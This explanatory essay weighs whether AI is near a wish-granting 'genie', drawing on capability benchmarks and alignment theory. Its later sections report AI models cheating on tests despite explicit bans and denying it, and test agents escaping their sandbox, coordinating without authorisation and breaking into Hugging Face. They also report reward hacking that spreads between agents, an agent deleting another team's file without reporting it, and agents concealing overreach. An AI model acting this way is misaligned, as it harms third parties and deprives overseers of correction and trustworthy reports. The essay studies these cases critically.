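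The estimate weakens the idea that AI plays only a supporting part in making better AI. It also shows why fixed weights matter less than they seem. Claude can't rewrite its own weights, but it can help design and train its successor, which can do the same for the model after that. Vinge's loop could run through a series of frozen models, each a little better at research than the last. This would be slower than a machine that edits itself, but still recursive.

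The rest of Riemer and Peter's argument still holds. People at Anthropic supervise the work and decide what to train, so humans still start the loop. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate Claude's role, and it covers only Anthropic, not OpenAI. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean that progress has become explosive. If the 26% is a share of working time, Claude's part takes no time, and everything else continues at its old pace, the same research would take 74% as long, making it about 35% faster. That is a large gain for a company but far from an intelligence explosion. The rise from under 1% in six months is more striking than the level, and if anything like it continued, Riemer and Peter would have to rely almost entirely on the point about human supervision.

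For the genie, the estimate bears only on how soon it might come, and not on whether AI can grant wishes.

### The charge of salesmanship

Marcus thinks Altman's remarks are publicity, and writes that outlandish claims are practically part of a modern chief executive's job. Others had already made the same charge. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw predictions of imminent human-level AI as marketing spin, and added that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into the industry. Quartz described Altman as "locked into promising the world" while OpenAI was losing money at a $500 billion valuation.

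OpenAI had a lot to gain in July 2026. It needed investors and lenders to believe in its enormous spending on computing, and ABC News reported that Altman was about to show its newest model to the Trump administration. It had also just let its models break into another company. Riemer and Peter argue that talk of an AI "going rogue" makes the technology look more impressive and excuses the engineering behind it, and talk of the singularity in the same week could have a similar effect. Fortune noted that some people called the breach a marketing stunt, though Hugging Face confirmed it happened.

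A motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. If Altman would be equally likely to say that a genie was close whether or not it was, his saying so gives listeners no reason to think it is either closer or further off than they already believed. In practice, his claim is probably very weak evidence that the genie is close, because he sees unreleased models that outsiders don't.

Altman may also believe the claim. Quartz recalled that in 2019 he wrote that the most successful people he knew believed in themselves almost to the point of delusion. The remark alone doesn't show whether he is sincere, and an investor would be wrong to rely on it without checking in either case.

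Commercial interest is a poor predictor of what people say about AI. Huang sells the chips that the whole boom depends on, yet he called the singularity talk made up. The critics have interests too. Riemer and Peter conclude that the world needs guardrails, governance and "most of all, education", and their university's page follows the article with an offer to develop custom courses, though that doesn't make them wrong about fixed weights.

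Altman's past forecasts, right about coding agents and wrong about GPT-4, are a better guide than his motives.

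## How much current systems can do on request

By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, yet they still failed most of the ordinary freelance jobs that researchers gave them. How likely a system is to fulfill a request depends a great deal on whether someone can easily check the result and how much of the work has to happen away from a computer.

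### Mathematics

Current AI systems come closest to granting "any wish" in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says that all the important zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which the function equals zero) lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. A million-dollar prize for a proof had gone unclaimed since 2000.

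On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for stretching, rotating and otherwise transforming a space. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such rule maps at least one line into itself. For decades mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics. The paper constructs an operator for which it doesn't. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

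OpenAI's result concerns multiplying large grids of numbers, an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI. The schoolbook method needs about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* that decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, which the proof rules out. With the new exponent, doubling the size of very large grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method, though the gain may never appear on a real chip.

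Announcements about famous problems don't show how often models succeed, because they leave out the problems that models tried and failed to solve. A fixed test is better for measuring a success rate. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

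These are wishes in a fairly strong sense, since nobody could have bought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at any price a few years ago. They are also unusually convenient, because the request is exact, everything happens inside a computer, and with proof-checking software no one has to trust the model. But access is narrower than Altman's picture suggests. A member of the public couldn't have typed in the invariant subspace problem and received Claude's answer, because Anthropic hadn't released the model that found it.

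### How long a job an agent can finish

Most practical wishes take many steps. The best-known measure of whether agents can manage them is the time horizon, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

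p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are and says nothing about how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

By May 2026 METR had so few long tasks that it called any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update METR published on 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months,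 or about tenfold each year. If this rate continued, agents could finish tasks that take a person a full working year (about 2,000 hours) in around 20 months.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works on these measurements at METR, guessed in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). A working week is about 40 hours, so the horizon is ending the year near the top of her range.

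Two analyses by statisticians help show which parts of the trend are reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This makes the early growth less impressive, but affects recent growth less, because difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond half an hour. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

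A bigger problem is that agents often can't finish real work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the AI research intern that the company announced in September as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet that definition without completing such tasks reliably. Agents completed only 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to figures that OpenAI published in November and Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

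In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to quantify the discrepancy by comparing time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. In another of his comparisons, a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

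Naam's conversion between the two scales is rough, and he acknowledges several objections, including that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. But METR gives reasons to expect a large gap between the scales. Its tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success. Its human testers know nothing about the project when they start, so they probably take longer than an employee would, which makes the agents' horizons look longer. METR also found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. The working-week figure is best read as the length of a very well specified job that an agent can complete about half the time.

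### Paid work to a client's standard

The Remote Labor Index is a much closer test of the genie claim because it measures whether a customer would accept the result. Researchers collected 240 real projects, worth about $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's.

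*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent matched or beat the professional on six projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 38 projects, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports gave 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The result predates GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models, which would probably do better.

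One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept it as finished work. AI models often fail this way, producing something recognisable and useful that a professional would still have to fix.

The projects cost clients $600 on average, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each. If it spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, including the money spent on failures. That excludes the cost of paying a person to check which deliveries are acceptable. Falling AI prices could quickly reduce the total.

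Epoch ran a smaller test, giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two averaged 65% on a marking scheme that applies the standards Epoch expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch later tested another round of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are among the strongest public models. None of the six met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Eleven tasks at one organisation is a tiny sample, but Epoch's staff know exactly what good work looks like there, which outside judges rarely do.

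### Why small errors matter so much

The 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job at 99% reliability per step assumes that errors are independent and nobody repairs them. If each step succeeds with probability p, a job of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 99% to 99.9%, a change that a user would hardly notice on any single step, increases the chance of finishing the 100-step job to 90%.

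Checking each step can have the same effect without a better model. Suppose a step fails 1% of the time, a check catches a share c of the failures, and the agent gets one retry with a 99% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × c × 0.99. A check that catches half the failures raises the 100-step job's chance of success from 37% to 60%. A check that catches 90% of them raises it to 90%, about the same as cutting the model's failure rate to 0.1% per step.

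The Center for AI Safety used this idea in its tests. It found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, and the first agent revises the work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center reports that adding the critic improved the results.

Retrying works best when errors are random, and many aren't. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with that last group.

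The check also has to be accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. Catching the fake required opening the 3D model, a kind of computer use that is also difficult for AI judges. Some mistakes can't be fixed by retrying, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

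On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, although the simple formula also predicts that longer projects should fail more often. The agents couldn't do some short projects, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. In October, Altman said on Cheeky Pint that people can now have a full 3D video game of anything they can think of in ten minutes. That may be true, but people will probably have to test the game's quality themselves.

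### Wishes that need the world to change

Even in software, where everything is digital, AI can increase the amount of work done far more than the results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

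Bottlenecks are one explanation. As a rough illustration, suppose writing code is 36% of the work of getting a release out, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases would then rise by 30%, as the researchers found. Even if coding became instantaneous, they would rise by only 56%, because somebody would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to ship it. Persistent agents may eventually take over some of that work, but they can't create demand for the software.

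Physical wishes face the same problem, and the machines that would carry them out are also less capable. Factory robots mostly repeat movements that engineers have planned, whereas a robot clearing out a stranger's garage would have to handle objects it has never encountered. Even Altman doesn't expect ordinary people to be able to direct a robot by typing until 2028 or 2029. Self-driving cars are an exception, because they can drive someone across town on request. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says they are safer than human drivers but that people resist them anyway.

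Altman in effect made a related concession a month after the genie remark, when he discussed economic inertia with David Senra. According to 字母榜's Chinese account of the interview, he said that everyone, himself included, had been too aggressive about timing. He partly welcomed the inertia because it makes the transition smoother. A fuller Chinese translation includes his example of people who kept renting films from Blockbuster when Netflix could already mail them DVDs. He was talking about how fast people adopt AI, so he didn't withdraw his claim that the genie is close. But many wishes depend on other people changing what they do, and by his own account those will take longer.

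AI companies use medicine as their example most often. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) accuses Altman of reversing his position on it in the same interview. The British magazine quotes him mocking people in AI who offer the world "a cure to all disease" and cheap goods in exchange for its autonomy. It then quotes the line about ten gigawatts and a cure for cancer from his 2025 blog post *Abundant Intelligence*.

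His words don't support the charge very well. He called the offer "a terrible sales pitch" because of what people would have to give up, and he didn't deny that AI could produce cures. According to 字母榜, he told Senra in the same conversation that AI could discover new physics and cure diseases, and that this might matter more than automating other tasks. The magazine also overstates the blog post, which said "maybe" and was about cancer, not all disease. In October he said of a cancer cure, "someday. Maybe it will", but he was imitating a sceptical member of the public. The magazine is more convincing when it points out that he was making fun of a promise he has used to sell his own company's plans.

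In a post that The New World also quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and that actually curing cancer would win back public trust.

Finding a promising drug is only part of curing a disease. Clinical trials take years because of regulation and because researchers have to watch for harm in real patients. Kapoor and colleagues think the usual argument stops too early, with one side assuming that superintelligence will remove these obstacles and the other treating them as permanent. They would rather ask whether drug testing itself could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. An AI system could help design those simulations, but regulators and the public would still have to accept them as evidence.

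### Is the rest only a matter of time?

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones, though they expect models to keep improving quickly. In their tests, agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

METR's November results were similar. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning, a program can reward correct proofs thousands of times an hour, but good choices of research direction can't be rewarded that quickly because they may take years to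 produce results.

The best reply is that AI is behind on open-ended work but improving in the same way. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though AI's level of ability differs widely between them. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge messy creative work, the best score rose sixfold in about eight months. In February an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own tasks, and the models failed all of them. By October the best models were earning about two-thirds of the marks on a broader set of tasks. On this view, AI will eventually do most of the things that critics say it can't.

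Both could be right, since a gap can widen while both sides improve. When FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index launched in 2025, the best scores were about 5% and 2.5%. In 2026 they were 97.6% and 15.8%. The mathematics score can barely rise further, so the gap between the two scores will narrow if the freelance work score improves at all, though this would mostly reflect the limits of the tests rather than a change in AI.

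The more important question is whether developers can build reliable checks for work that has no right answer. If they can, they can train models on that work and let agents correct themselves, much as they do with code. The automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as it should have, which is evidence that developers couldn't build such checks well by mid-2026. But it ranked the models in roughly the right order, and a judge that ranks work correctly may be good enough for training even if it passes too much of it. The trend in freelance work makes a permanent barrier look unlikely, but it doesn't show that systems will learn good research judgement as fast as they learned to write good proofs.

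### Which wishes come true

In the table, a wish counts as granted if a system can usually deliver an acceptable result when asked, and as partly granted if the system often fails or leaves a person to finish the job.

| Wish | December 2026 | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve a hard, precisely stated mathematics problem with a known answer | Granted | Few |
| Settle a famous open conjecture | Granted in some cases | The success rate is unknown, and some of the models are not public |
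| Make a small program or simple game from a description | Granted | The user still has to try it out |
| Finish a well-specified software job of about a week | Partly, about half the time | Reliability, and writing the specification |
| Deliver freelance design, video or audio work that a client would accept | Partly, about one project in six as of July | Professional finish, and checking the result |
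| Produce original research or choose a good research direction | Not yet without people steering it | No quick test of success |
| Launch a product that people want | Partly, since AI can write much of the code | Decisions, testing and customers |
| Cure a disease | Not yet | Experiments, clinical trials and approval |
| Do any chore around the house | Not yet | Robots |

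## Whether the system does what the asker means

Genies in stories usually grant the wish, but its other effects cause trouble. People writing about machines were using magical wish-granters as a warning more than sixty years before Altman used one to describe progress.

### The genie as a warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), expected machines to follow instructions literally, as magic grants wishes in stories. He made the comparison in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science in 1960, where he retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". In the story, a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, someone from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

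He worried most about speed. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, he wrote, its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. People who can watch a machine and correct it need much less foresight, so the argument applies more to a persistent agent working overnight than to a chatbot.

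Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a wish-granter without magic in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His "Outcome Pump" is a device with no mind that makes a chosen outcome more likely. In his example, your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you can't reach her, so you set the pump to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her high into the air, which takes her far from the centre but kills her.

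Adding that she must be alive is not enough, because she could survive with terrible injuries. The wish would have to rule those out too, and each new version would permit some other bad outcome. The pump also has a regret button, and it steers away from futures in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can press the button, which satisfies that condition. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." People judge outcomes by many values they would never think to mention, and a device that searches every possible future can find one that fulfills the stated wish but violates those values.

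The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "genie" a more technical meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without further orders. Bostrom wanted any genie to follow the intention behind a command, because a superintelligent genie that took commands literally might kill its user and everyone else the first time someone used it. He suggested that a genie could describe the likely result and ask for confirmation before acting. He also thought genies and sovereigns differ less than they seem to.

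Altman's three waves of products roughly follow the same progression. A chatbot is mostly an oracle, a coding agent is a genie, and a persistent agent with a standing job starts to resemble a sovereign. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) describes a memo in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, goes further and foresees "sovereign agents" with no human owner and no single location where somebody could shut them down.

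### What happens to whatever a wish leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models the literal genie mathematically. In the model, a person values every attribute of the world but gives the system a proxy goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper proves that, under these conditions, a system that keeps improving its score on the proxy goal ends up driving every unmentioned attribute to its lowest possible level. It also gives conditions under which the person's loss has no limit.

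The system needs no ill will for this to happen. It could raise its score by taking any resources it uses on attributes outside its goal and using them on attributes inside the goal, so it does this until there are none left to move.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a driverless taxi has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, s, and safety, a, and the passenger's true satisfaction is

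U = √s + √a, with s + a = 10

The square roots mean that each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. A passenger who wishes for speed alone gets s = 10 and a = 0, which is worth √10, or about 3.16. To find the best split, substitute a = 10 − s and set the slope of U to zero:

1/(2√s) − 1/(2√(10 − s)) = 0

This gives s = 5. The even split is worth 2√5, or about 4.47, so wishing for speed yields only 71% of the value the same taxi could have provided.

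Now suppose that the taxi starts out very cautious and obeys the wish one step at a time.

| Speed (the proxy goal) | Safety | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Asking for speed helps at first, so anyone testing a weak taxi that could only reach 5 would conclude that the wish works. A more capable taxi given the same wish leaves the passenger worse off than before the request. Most of the harm comes at the end. Going from 5 to 6 leaves the passenger about 0.02 worse off, compared with 0.84 for going from 9 to 10.

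Because the losses are concentrated there, a crude safeguard helps a lot. A passenger who asks for as much speed as possible but insists on at least one unit of safety gets 4.00, or 89% of the best result, without knowing the ideal balance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two broader remedies. The system can leave unmentioned attributes roughly as it found them, or the person can keep revising the goal as the work proceeds. In the taxi, the first remedy would block the wish, since every unit of speed reduces safety. The second works perfectly if the passenger says "that's fast enough" at 5 units of speed.

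The square roots make the harm in this example mild, because a taxi with no safety still scores 3.16. If the true value were log s + log a, losing the last bit of safety would be infinitely bad, which is closer to how passengers feel about crashes. However, the proof assumes that the attributes compete, that the goal stays fixed and that the system pursues it as far as possible. A system that stops at "good enough" needn't cause this harm.

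Real systems have behaved this way for years. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

### The reply: language models get the point

That boat agent had no knowledge of races. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly say what they want, complain about getting something else and explain what they meant. Someone who asks for a restaurant "where my sister can eat" will get one that suits her allergy, even though the request doesn't mention it. A current chatbot, asked how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building, will recommend calling the fire brigade, not blowing up the gas main. In the taxi example, the model would infer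 the missing √a when the passenger mentions only speed.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, used this to criticize the older arguments. He argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as most people, and that getting human values into a machine had therefore proved easier than Yudkowsky and Bostrom had led readers to expect. Yudkowsky objected that he had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people. He later added a note to the top of his 2007 essay saying it was about how hard it is to get a system to act on that understanding. Rob Bensinger, then his colleague, had summed up the point in the title of a 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

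Barnett's argument shows that the literal genie is a poor description of everyday requests. Very few people who ask a 2026 model for something get a harmful result that fits their words but not their intent. Misunderstandings still happen, particularly when the model lacks context, which Altman considers the main current limit. They are easy to fix by giving the model more information or having it ask a question.

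A system may misunderstand a wish, or it may understand the wish and still do something else. More information won't fix the second fault. The two can look the same to the person who made the wish, so telling them apart requires either seeing the system's reasoning or running an experiment that leaves no doubt about what the person wanted.

### Spelling out the wish

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran an experiment of that kind for the security company Dreadnode. He gave 22 of the most advanced models of the time 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The study audited all 1,518 runs individually.

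With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The harshest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

That is a reduction of about three-quarters, so wording a wish carefully does help. It also suggests that some of the original cheating was a sort of misunderstanding. If nobody has said that the internet is off limits, looking up an answer is arguably just resourceful. The remaining 8.5% is harder to excuse, because those instructions were explicit. However, all the tasks were about hacking, which rewards finding an unexpected way in, and models may cheat less on other work.

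The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a similar result with five of them. All five cheated on cyber tasks and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Four older models were more candid in an earlier experiment. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes giving them a simple sorting task that was impossible to complete honestly. The agents often hacked the tests even when the prompt explicitly banned it, and often acknowledged that they were cheating to avoid failing.

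### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of a system understanding a wish without acting on it came a few days before Altman's interview. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, and had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July.

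Agents that got stuck broke out of their closed test environment, began sending each other messages OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for something that would help them pass. 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a "rather narrow testing goal". The model behind most of the activity was an internal research prototype that the company had never planned to release.

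OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It gave them a proxy goal, a favorable verdict from an automatic grader, and the agents pursued that. OpenAI found that many already had the correct answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of this. The break-in didn't raise their scores, so the agents failed OpenAI's purpose and gained nothing on the proxy goal.

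A genie that took wishes literally wouldn't have known that anything was amiss, but some of these agents explicitly recognised it in their written reasoning. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then went ahead to get a solution. Another hesitated to interfere with a real company's systems until another agent posted permission to proceed and a six-minute deadline. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack although they realised it was out of scope and unethical.

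Some agents refused, and one reasoned about what the others were doing: "Clearly unethical. We won't." The models had evidently learned where the boundary was, but whether an agent respected it depended partly on which other agents it had met.

How far this applies to a customer making a request is less clear. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside the production version of ChatGPT, with its usual standing instructions. The company says its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests. Both findings are reassuring about products, though OpenAI reached them after it knew what to look for. One of its teams had seen some of the unauthorised messages in late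 May, and the people who handled the first security problems in July didn't grasp their significance.

OpenAI thinks impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Its agents rarely gave up, and those that spent longest reasoning tried the riskiest things. An agent given a task with no honest solution can only fail or cheat, and training had rewarded success. The company is therefore adding graders that check how a model completed a task and reward it for spotting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. A system that can admit it can't do a task would be less impressive than a genie that grants any wish, but much safer.

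Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, has since tested the influence of other agents in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

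These results matter because granting a large wish will probably take many agents. A test of one agent alone could badly underestimate what a team of the same agents would do.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Most people won't ask an AI system to hack anything. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in early December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

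Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The deletion freed up space, so the agent did what it was asked on the narrowest reading of the request.

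| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely, even among models from the same company. Google made both the model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and the one that cheated in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains each model, and that developers can reduce it while making their models more capable.

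The exact order near the top means little. Claude Opus 5.5's figure is 4.1%, but the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, and it publishes a conflict-of-interest policy to address this.

Even at the best figure, 0.8% per job, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 independent jobs is about 55%. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because a test of cheating has to provide opportunities to cheat and many real jobs offer none. But an owner who sleeps while the agent works may never find out which job it cheated on.

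Users report a more mundane problem, overeagerness, where an agent does more than they requested. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, sorted by a language model. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of them, destructive actions for 17.2%, and reward hacking for 6.0%. Nearly four-fifths of the incidents did negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% did severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and satisfied users rarely post, so the collection is some evidence of the kinds of failure but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

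A stricter collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and also acted to conceal this or avoid detection. Concealment is worse for the asker than cheating because it removes the one remedy that works in the taxi example, watching the result and saying stop.

### The model OpenAI held back

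Deception was also one reason why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back for further directions. That is almost the reverse of Bostrom's genie, which describes what it is about to do and waits for approval.

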